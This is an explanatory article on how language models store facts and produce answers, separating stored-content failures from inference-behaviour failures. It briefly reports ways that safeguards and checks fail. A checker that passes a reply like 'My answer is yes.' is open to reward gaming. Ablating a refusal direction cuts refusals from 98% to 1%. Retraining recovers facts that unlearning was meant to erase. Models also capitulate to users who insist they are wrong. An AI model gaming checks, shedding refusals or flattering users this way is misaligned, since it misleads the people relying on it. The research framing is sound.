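# Stored content and inference behaviour as sources of language model failures

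## How a language model learns facts and produces answers

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, write, program and ask for advice. Their familiar failures include stating falsehoods, repeating private details about real people, explaining dangerous procedures, and abandoning correct answers when a user objects. Some of these failures come from stored content, the specific information a model holds, such as a fact, a passage or a person's address. Others come from inference behaviour, which is how the model uses stored content and the user's input to produce an answer. The difference matters because deleting a fact does not stop a model from guessing, and a model trained to refuse a question can still hold the answer. Telling the two apart requires some understanding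 of how a fact gets from a training text into a reply.

### From text to probabilities

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes one common scheme, which splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The network turns each number into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of values) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, which update each vector using the text before it. For example, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

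The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed when people use the model. Internal activations are the intermediate values that the network computes from the weights and a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. Training stores facts in the weights. A document that a user pastes into the chat affects only the activations for that conversation, so the model does not retain the document's facts after the conversation ends.

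After the last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, *z*. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(token) = exp(z of that token) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model that has read "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". These probabilities are about text, and Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a high probability marks a continuation as typical, not necessarily correct. Calibration, a separate property, is how closely a model's probabilities match how often its answers are right.

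Researchers can also examine the activations directly, usually with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some piece of information from them. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that Bürger and colleagues built in 2024 for Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. Bürger's team recorded the model's activations as it processed true and false statements, then trained the probe to tell which statements were true. Using activations from the model's twelfth layer, the probe classified new, unambiguous statements correctly 94% of the time. So a model can produce a false sentence even though its activations contain a signal, which a probe can detect, that the sentence is false.

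A probe can succeed in reading information from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information when it answers. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because most probes are linear (they compute a weighted sum of the activations), and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

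### What each stage of training rewards

Developers usually train a model in four stages. Each stage adjusts the same weights, but the standard of success changes.

Pretraining is by far the largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual token more likely. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. For example, if the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08, the penalty is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". The model learns facts by reducing this penalty. If it meets many sentences naming the author of *A Room of One's Own*, it lowers its penalty by making "Virginia Woolf" likely in that position. It can learn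 a popular error or somebody's phone number in the same way, because pretraining rewards only a match with the text.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied fact learning under controlled conditions. They trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a name and six attributes, including a birthdate, a university and an employer. To separate knowledge from rote repetition, they tested the models on sentences whose wording was new for the person described. Learning went through three phases. The models first picked up general statistics, such as which employers are common. Performance then stalled, and the stall lasted longer when there were more people to learn about. After the stall, the models began to connect individuals with their own attributes. In ordinary pretraining, *LMEnt* (2025) found that models keep learning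 and forgetting facts throughout, and forget even some that occur very often in the text.

A model that has only been pretrained has learned many facts but is awkward to use. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early system that, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, replied with another request, to explain the theory of gravity. In supervised fine-tuning, developers address this by collecting instructions with example answers and training the model to predict each answer, token by token, given the instruction. The model learns to imitate the examples, including their tone, length and readiness to refuse. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as shaping how the model responds more than adding new capability. It is also a poor way to add facts. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on facts about new people, the models quickly lost much of what they had learned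 about earlier people and learned the new facts slowly.

In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a judge (a person or another model) has marked one as better. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, so it rewards the judge's approval. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce some pairs from a public dataset. For the question "What is malaria?", the chosen answer gives a definition from a health agency and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." That choice seems reasonable, but it also penalizes admitting ignorance. In another pair, about whether ketchup is a smoothie, the chosen answer is false, but the judge preferred it to a bare "Yes."

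Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the judge with a program. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, the program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that this stage can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally, because it trains on the model's own attempts. The reward covers only what the program checks. Jurafsky and Martin show a task that asks whether the moon landing was government propaganda and requires the reply to include one of three set phrases. The checker looks only for the phrase, so "My answer is yes." passes.

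Most companies keep their training data secret, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models of the same name from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit. The larger model, with 32 billion weights, was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens in the main part of pretraining. The version that reasons before answering was then trained on roughly 2.25 million prompts with example answers, 200,000 preference pairs and about 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. In the mathematics tasks, the checker gave a score of 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise, so a lucky guess scored 1 and "I don't know" scored 0.

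Ettinger and colleagues also tested the model after each of the later stages. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 85.3 after supervised fine-tuning and 86.4 after the last stage. Between those two points, its score on PopQA, which asks short factual questions, fell from 33.1 to 30.9, and its score on IFBench, which tests following precise instructions, rose from 37.0 to 68.1. As far as these tests can measure, the later stages changed how the model answered far more than they changed its knowledge. MMLU also tests reasoning, so a steady score does not prove that the model kept every fact.

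### From probabilities to an answer

After training, the model produces an answer one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, a rule picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. Picking the tokens is called decoding, and it can determine whether an answer is right.

Suppose a user asks in which year a certain bridge opened, and the model gives three candidate years, each treated as a single token, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it returns the first year every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it returns the first year half the time. Most systems that sample also divide every score by a temperature, *T*, before the softmax. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formula. This is equivalent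 to raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results so they sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so the three probabilities become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

| Decoding rule | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
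| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

If the first year is correct, greedy decoding is always right, plain sampling is wrong half the time, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 is wrong about a third of the time. If the second year is correct, greedy decoding is always wrong, even though the model gives the truth a probability of 0.3, and plain sampling is right more often than sampling at 0.5. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that temperature has no effect on the model's stored knowledge. The weights are identical in all four rows, so one wrong answer is weak evidence that a fact is missing.

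A language model treats the tokens it has already generated as part of the text to continue, so each choice of token affects more of the output when the answer is longer. For example, if the model generates a wrong first name, the matching wrong surname becomes likely.

Current models commonly write out their reasoning before the answer. This helps with mathematics problems because the model can work in steps. It also helps with questions like the one about the bridge, where there is nothing to work out, though the reason is less obvious. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models whose reasoning they could switch on and off, which kept the weights constant. In one experiment they replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on 1,000 hard factual questions was 20.6% without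 reasoning and 26.2% with this filler. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so length itself mattered. Every additional token means another pass through the network, and the model seems able to use the extra computation to find a fact that it would otherwise miss.

The filler stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens, and it never matched real reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues found that in real reasoning, the model tended to recall facts related to the question. They extracted short lists of these facts, removed any statement that gave the answer away, and put the lists in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. However, reasoning that contained invented facts led to wrong final answers substantially more often.

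### Where developers can intervene

Each common remedy acts at a particular point in this process. Data filtering removes chosen material from the training data before training starts. Unlearning changes the weights of a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Knowledge editing changes selected weights so that the model states a different fact, which requires some idea of where the network stores the original fact. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on a smaller dataset. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the activations while the model answers. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that this vector is often a direction found by a probe. Retrieval fetches documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

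### Four failures

A language model asked for the birthdate of a little-known engineer may invent a full date. Zucchet and colleagues observed a similar error in small-scale experiments. As soon as their models began to learn facts about the people in the training data, they also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people who were not in it.

Another user asks where a named private citizen lives, and the model gives her correct street address. Web data contain a good deal of personal information, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that filtering does not always remove it. The model may have reproduced the address from a page in its training data or inferred it from clues.

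A third user asks about a step in growing a dangerous pathogen, and the model supplies an accurate laboratory fact. Developers include refusals in their fine-tuning examples to prevent such replies, but a model that refuses may still store the fact.

The last case needs no special knowledge to reproduce, and Jurafsky and Martin set it as an exercise for students. The user asks a model a question, then tells it firmly that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model often apologises and replaces a correct answer with an incorrect one, though the only change is that the prompt now contains the user's objection.

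## What it means for a failure to lie in stored content or in inference behaviour

Content failures and behaviour failures are better distinguished by what change would end them than by where they are located in the model. Both are located in the weights, since every stage of training adjusts the same weights. A tendency to agree with users is as much a property of the weights as the stored year in which a bridge opened.

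### A definition by counterfactuals

A failure lies in stored content if fixing it requires adding, correcting or removing a specific piece of information. It lies in inference behaviour if it can be fixed without changing that information. Suppose a model gives the wrong founding year for the World Health Organization. The failure lies in inference behaviour if the model gives the right year when the user rewords the question, and in stored content if nothing works except supplying the date.

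Applying this definition requires a standard for whether the weights hold an item at all. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer one and use the WHO as their example. The organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which it dates from 1949, and in which developers train the same model in the same way. If the weights would differ predictably between the two worlds, they hold the date. If they would differ only through the randomness of training, they do not. Deeb and Roger write the condition for complete removal as

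I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights after training and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally likely years, it runs from 0 (the weights reveal nothing about the date) to 1 bit (the weights settle it). The condition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess, because a general sense of history already rules out most dates.

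The same comparison shows why a habit is not a stored item. A model that guesses whenever it lacks a date would guess whether the year was 1948 or 1949, so the habit carries no information about which year is correct.

Under this definition, the change that ends the failure must not supply the answer. A retrieved document that contains the founding date will usually correct the reply, but the correction does not show whether the weights already held the date. Where a failure lies also depends on what counts as the failure. Training a model to refuse is enough if the problem is that it explains a dangerous procedure to an ordinary user, even though the knowledge stays in place. If the problem is that a determined attacker could extract the procedure, only removing the knowledge ends it.

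### Recall, decoding and habit

Inference behaviour has several parts that can fail separately. A decoding failure can be fixed by changing only the rule for picking tokens. For example, greedy decoding may never return a bridge's true opening year, while sampling sometimes does. In a recall failure, the weights hold the fact, but the model gives it too little probability when answering this question. Rewording the question or allowing more computation can raise that probability. A habit pushes the answers to many questions in the same direction, regardless of the facts in each case.

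*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) documents an extreme habit in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model. The researchers gave the model 1,200 sets of premises, each with a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It always scored YES above NO, though usually by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. In a random pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one had the larger margin about 89% of the time. The researchers then required a larger margin before accepting YES. This single correction, fitted on arguments with other logical structures, raised accuracy to 81%. It contains no information about any particular argument, so the failure was a habit of answering YES.

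Recall and decoding failures are easier to confuse, since a wrong answer may come from bad probabilities or from chance in sampling. Sampling many answers and keeping the most common one can help separate the two. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) did this with 32 answers per factual question and gained very little accuracy. The models' probabilities often favoured a wrong answer, so a better way of choosing among the answers could not help much.

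### Tests and their limits

The easiest test is to reword the question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) base two definitions on this test in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They count a fact as encoded if the model gets it right in more than half of its gradable responses to at least one prompt that closely resembles the source text. They count it as known only if the model passes the same threshold on four differently worded questions, two of which reverse the direction of the fact. Passing on one prompt is enough for encoding because a fact that nobody could guess must have come from the weights. They switch off reasoning when they test encoding to keep the model from working the answer out from other facts.

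Re-asking can also point to a remedy. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) found that instructing a model to be factual corrected 9% to 51% of errors on facts it had been shown to store, and at most about 3% of errors on facts it lacked. But repeated failure to produce a fact is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Yang and colleagues selected questions that their models never answered correctly in 128 samples. After further training on other facts, the models answered 6% to 13% of these questions correctly, though some of those answers may have been good guesses.

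Probing can detect information that does not appear in a model's answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measure knowledge of a fact by pairing every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. Two correct answers and five wrong ones make ten pairs, so a method that orders eight of them correctly gets a result of 0.8. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations. Across three open models and about 1,700 questions, the probe's result was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best result from output probabilities. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

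A gap like this needs careful controls before it counts as evidence of hidden content. In the experiment by Villuri and colleagues, a probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 96% of the time, but the model's own YES and NO scores did so 89% of the time, so most of the information had reached the output. They also found that when models write free answers, ten surface features of the text can predict correctness as well as a probe does. A probe may therefore learn what correct answers tend to look like.

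Some reported gaps are also between different kinds of measure. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a probe on a 7-billion-weight model that separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with a ranking score of 98.2%, while the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. A model can rank cases very well and still miss most hazards if its threshold for flagging them is too high. The paper also reports that interventions on the model's internals could not correct the errors, even though the probe could detect the hazards.

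Probes can also miss information. Deeb and Roger point to models trained with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts activations on hazardous prompts. Probes on these models performed poorly, but carefully written prompts still drew out the knowledge. If a second language model replaces the probe and describes the activations in words, it can add information that the activations don't contain. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this approach with facts about invented people that only the describing model had learned, and some of those facts appeared in its descriptions of the other model's activations.

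Intervening on activations tests whether a signal affects the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another. They copied activations from the successful run into the failing one about three quarters of the way through the network. Depending on the model, this corrected the first token of the answer in 56% to 89% of cases, while activations from a successful run on a different question did so in at most 12%. Everything they copied came from the same weights, so the result is good evidence of recall failure. However, they had only 18 to 45 pairs of successful and failing runs per model.

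Another of Ruscio and Thompson's edits shows how an intervention can mislead. They raised the model's support for the correct first token to the level typical of its successes, and the token then ranked first in 83% to 92% of all failures. But they had to know the correct answer to choose which token to raise, so the edit could work whether or not the model held the fact. It worked no better on questions where the correct token was readable in earlier layers, and the complete answer was right in only 31% to 38% of the failures.

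Retraining a model after unlearning tests whether the unlearning deleted information or only hid it. Retraining on all the deleted facts would teach them again, so Deeb and Roger divide the facts into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group doesn't help with guessing the other. They retrain the model on one group and test it on the other. Any recovery on the test group must come from information that survived. For facts learned in pretraining, this retraining restored 88% of the original accuracy. If accuracy stays low, the information is probably gone, but a stronger attack might still find it. Counting the training steps a model needs to relearn a fact is less informative, because there is no reliable baseline for how many steps it would need if the fact were really gone.

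Comparing checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from successive training stages, can show which stage changed an answer. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. They had removed every test question about a fact in the training set, so most of the gain probably came from better recall. On SimpleQA, where the model had been right only about 5% of the time, the training did not help. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) likewise attributes gains on unseen questions to better access to existing knowledge.

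Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the internals of models before and after the later training stages. They replaced activations one position at a time to map which ones the models' judgments about facts depended on. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps for the pretrained and final versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on every dataset. But matching maps do not prove that each fact survived, and the facts were very simple, such as which country a city is in.

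### Loss curvature and the components of a weight matrix

The counterfactual definition does not require content and behaviour to occupy different parts of a network. They could be so entangled that no change to the weights affects one without the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that the two are at least partly separable.

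The method starts from the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training reduces. A small change to the weights may raise the loss sharply or barely affect it, depending on the direction of the change. Curvature, the second derivative of the loss, measures this sensitivity. For a single memorized passage, the loss is sharply curved in some directions because a slight change ruins the recitation, but these directions differ from passage to passage.

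Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every text. The average curvature is 0.01 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Memorization should therefore depend on directions that are flat when averaged over a large body of text, and mechanisms that many texts share should depend on curved ones.

Calculating the full curvature of a large model is not feasible, since it has an entry for every pair of weights. Merullo and colleagues used an established approximation called K-FAC, which handles one weight matrix at a time. They ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, a predecessor of the Olmo 3 models. For each weight matrix W, they recorded the activations *a* that entered it and the gradients *g* at its output, which show how sensitive the loss is to each output value. They then computed two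 matrices:

A = average of *a a*ᵀ, and G = average of *g g*ᵀ

The eigenvectors of A, written *v*, are characteristic patterns in the input. The eigenvectors of G, written *u*, are patterns in the output that affect the loss. Together they split W into components that each connect one input pattern to one output pattern:

W = sum over all *i* and *j* of C_ij *u*_i *v*_jᵀ, where C_ij = *u*_iᵀ W *v*_j

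The approximate curvature of a component is the product of its two eigenvalues, one from G and one from A. Merullo and colleagues ranked the components by this product, kept the highest-ranked ones that together account for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They made this edit to two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of a 32-layer model.

Even before the edit, memorized and ordinary text activated different parts of the spectrum. Merullo and colleagues called a passage memorized if the model, given 64 tokens of it, reproduced the next 48 exactly. At one late layer, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to ordinary text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text.

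The edit had very different effects on different tasks:

| Task | Type | Before (%) | After (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from training data | Recitation | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Historical quotations | Recitation | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16 |
| GSM8K word problems | Arithmetic | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66 |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | Arithmetic | 23.4 | 15.8 | 68 |
| TriviaQA | Closed-book facts | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83 |
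| Relations, such as a country's capital | Closed-book facts | 74.9 | 64.4 | 86 |
| TriviaQA with a source article | Open-book facts | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95 |
| OpenBookQA with the relevant fact | Open-book facts | 88.8 | 89.4 | 101 |
| Formal fallacies | Logical reasoning | 54.0 | 52.0 | 96 |
| Boolean expressions | Logical reasoning | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106 |

TriviaQA gives the clearest comparison because it has both a closed-book and an open-book form. The edited model's accuracy fell by 13.2 percentage points when it answered from its weights, but by only 4.0 when the prompt included the relevant article. The model could still understand questions and find answers in a text, but it was worse at producing facts unaided. Accuracy fell most on rarer facts. It hardly changed for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the original model for the heads of companies.

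Arithmetic suffered more than closed-book facts did, even though its rules are general, like those of logic, which survived. In one problem, the edited model had to add up three flocks of sheep. It correctly worked out that they contained 20, 80 and 160 animals, using the same steps as the original model, then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. A model of this size may memorize many individual sums, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use, which would look as flat on average as memorized sums. Merullo and colleagues could not tell which explanation is right.

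A parallel experiment with images had a clearer result. The researchers trained an image classifier on data in which 10% of the pictures had random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them. Before the edit, the classifier reproduced 82% of these false labels and gave the true label for 11% of the pictures. After the edit, it reproduced 3.5% and gave the true label for 67%. Its accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier already had the general ability to recognize the mislabeled pictures, but the memorized labels had overridden it.

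The edit to the language model did more general damage, raising the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text) from 19.0 to 22.8. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased any memories permanently, and they expect that further training could bring some back. More importantly, curvature separates narrowly used components from widely shared ones, which only partly matches the distinction between content and behaviour. The fall in closed-book accuracy could mean that the edit removed facts or that it damaged the pathways for recalling them, and none of the tasks tested habits such as refusing or agreeing.

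### Hard cases

Some failures are difficult to place even with a clear definition. One example is a popular misconception, such as the belief that people use only a tenth of their brains. TruthfulQA, a test that Ruscio and Thompson cite, covers common falsehoods like this. A model may have learned the claim from thousands of documents, so removing one would change little. The relevant item of information is the claim itself, wherever it appeared. Many other documents correct it, and the weights may hold the correction too. If a model repeats the claim but rejects it when a user asks what neuroscientists think, the failure lies in inference behaviour. If the model has never learned the correction, the failure lies in stored content.

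A fact that only one phrasing elicits is also hard to classify. Calderon and colleagues give the example of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may name the club when a user asks about Oasis but fail to name the band when a user asks about the club. By the counterfactual definition this is a recall failure, because the weights hold the information. Calderon and colleagues found that in multiple-choice tests, models were as good at recognizing the correct answer to reversed questions as to direct ones. In those cases, at least, the stored information seems to support more than reciting a sentence, which weakens the objection that the model has stored only a string of words and not the connection between the band and the club.

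The third case is a model that refuses to give information stored in its weights. Du and colleagues found a direction in the activations of the final version of Llama-3.1-8B that controls refusal. The model normally refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but only 1% once they removed this direction. When they instead removed the corresponding direction found in the pretrained model, the final model still refused 95%, so the later training had changed how the model refuses. Removing a direction adds no knowledge of chemistry or biology to the weights, so the refusal lies in inference behaviour. However, the researchers only checked whether replies began with phrases such as "I can't", and a reply without such a phrase may still be inaccurate or useless.

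Many failures have both a content part and a behaviour part. When a model invents a birthdate for a little-known engineer, it lacks the date and guesses instead of abstaining. Supplying the date corrects this answer, but the model will still guess about other people. Training it to abstain prevents the false statement, but the user still has no date. When a model leaks a home address, the content part is that it has stored the address, and the behaviour part is that it discloses it. Removing the address protects one person from anyone who uses the model. Training the model to withhold private addresses can protect many people, but the addresses remain in the weights.

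## Wrong answers from missing facts and from facts the model fails to recall

A model may give a wrong birthdate because its weights lack the date or because it fails to recall a date they hold. Accuracy scores don't distinguish between the two. Researchers have usually attributed errors about obscure people and places to missing facts, which larger models and more training data should supply. Work from 2025 and 2026 points to failed recall instead, at least for strong models and facts from Wikipedia, though how strongly depends on the standard for deciding that a model holds a fact.

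### Encoded and known facts

The thresholds that Calderon and colleagues set for encoded and known facts apply to a score for a single question. The model answers the question eight times, and another language model grades the answers. The score of a question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Answers that are only partly right, or that the grader cannot assess, do not count. Three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four ungradable ones therefore give a score of 0.75. For a fact f, the two definitions are:

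f is encoded if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one q in E(f)

f is known if g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q(f)

E(f) contains two prompts that begin with the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact. One stops just before the answer for the model to continue, and the other ends with a question. The four questions in Q(f) don't include that text. Two are direct and ask for the item that comes later in the passage, and two are reversed and ask for the earlier item.

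In the Oasis example, the text mentions the band before the Boardwalk club. Suppose a model continues the passage with "the Boardwalk" in seven of eight attempts. The fact then counts as encoded, regardless of the model's other results. When asked where Oasis played its first gig, the model names the club in six of eight answers to one wording of the question and seven of eight to another. When asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk, again in two wordings, it names Oasis in only three of eight answers and two of eight. These last two scores are below 0.5, so the fact is encoded but not known.

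Calderon and colleagues then repeat the four questions with thinking, meaning any reasoning a model writes before its answer. If all four scores now pass, the fact's profile is "recall with thinking". If any score still fails, the profile is "recall failure". There are three other profiles. "Direct recall" means the fact is encoded and known without thinking, and "encoding failure" means it is neither encoded nor known. "Inference without encoding" means the model gets an unencoded fact right only by thinking. It might do this by combining other facts, such as that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.

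### What strong models store and what they recall

The benchmark contains 2,150 facts, each with ten questions: two for encoding, four for knowledge and four multiple-choice versions. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model, chose the facts from Wikipedia pages, under instructions to avoid answers that a reader could guess from the preceding text. The instructions give "South Africa" as a bad choice in a sentence about an airline based in Johannesburg. Calderon and colleagues dropped a fact if a web search turned up more than one defensible answer to any of its questions. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI and graded more than four million answers. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models.

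| Profile | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models at the time, encode 98% and 95% of the facts. Without thinking, they fail to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. Thinking cuts those shares to 11% and 12%. Across the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovers 40% to 65% of the facts that are encoded but not directly known.

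In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23% between the models with 1 billion and 27 billion weights, while recall failures rise from 13% to 32%. A fact can only become a recall failure once the model has encoded it, so a model that stores more has more to fail on. Recall itself improves with size, from about 6% of encoded facts recalled directly in the smallest model to about 47% in the largest, but it starts so low that recall failures outnumber encoding failures in the largest model. These figures support a milder conclusion than that of Calderon and colleagues, who conclude that scale increases what a model stores without necessarily improving what it can access.

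Rare facts follow the same pattern. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited and most visited fifths of Wikipedia pages. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of more than 21 points. It therefore directly recalled about 60% of all the rare facts. Encoding them at the same rate as popular facts, without better recall, would raise that to only about 63%. Page views are a rough substitute for how often a fact appears in training data, which the companies do not publish.

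Reversed questions are harder too. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reversed questions for 74.0%. The earlier finding that models can pick out the right answer to a reversed question in a multiple-choice test suggests that this gap comes from recall. Thinking narrows the gap to about 2 points. It also improves recall of rare facts more than recall of popular ones, by 20 points compared with 11 in Gemini-3-Pro.

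Calderon and colleagues found that rewording a question without changing its direction had no significant effect on average. They ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions that borrowed phrases from Wikipedia with more conversational versions.

### Asking the same question in other words

An average can hide a great deal of movement, because a new wording may gain some questions and lose others. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, looked at individual questions. They asked two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, factual questions from the TriviaQA and SimpleQA tests. Whenever a model answered wrongly, they asked again with up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five decoding settings. None of these changes adds information about the answer. Each error then gets one of three labels:

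- A semantic illusion is an error that at least one of the variants corrects.
- An expressed uncertainty is an error that no variant corrects, but where the model admits doubt at least once.
- A confabulation is an error that no variant corrects and where the model never admits doubt.

The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. In a language model, a semantic illusion is evidence of a recall failure. A confabulation may mean that the model lacks the fact, or that none of the variants got the model to recall it.

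Kim and colleagues first used three instructions that asked only for a short answer. They then added a fourth that told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. With ten paraphrases per question, the errors divided as follows:

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| With an invitation to say "I don't know" | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

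More than half of the errors are semantic illusions under either set of instructions. Inviting the models to abstain turns most confabulations into admissions of doubt, so much of the apparent confidence depends on the instructions. Why models guess without that invitation is a separate question about their habits. The figures don't show that the models would usually admit ignorance if given the option, because a single "I don't know" among all the variants is enough to stop an error from counting as a confabulation.

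Whether an error is labelled a semantic illusion or a confabulation predicts which existing methods can fix it. Kim and colleagues ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving them only the original questions. Methods that rely on a model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside knowledge did best on confabulations, correcting about 20%. Methods that change the decoding or check the finished answer corrected almost no errors.

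Methods that add outside knowledge should be well suited to correcting confabulations, so 20% is a poor result. Even these methods corrected a smaller share of confabulations than of semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added knowledge often isn't what the model lacks.

### Confident errors about facts the model knows

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found many recall failures that a simple check for signs of doubt, such as a low probability for the answer, would miss. As a demanding test of knowledge, they first selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They then added a short introduction before the same questions and kept the cases where the model answered wrongly.

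One introduction is written as if by a child who wants help with a school project. The other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test. Alice is described as the smarter of the two, but Bob gives the answer. Some errors in the Bob version may come from the model imitating a weaker student, which would still be a failure of inference behaviour but not quite a failure to recall. The child version also produced confident errors, although it has no such character.

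Simhi and colleagues used three measures to identify confident errors: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, and how much the meaning varied across repeated answers. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as confident. In these cases, the model had shown evidence of storing the correct answer but gave a different one, with at least as much confidence as it typically has when it is right.

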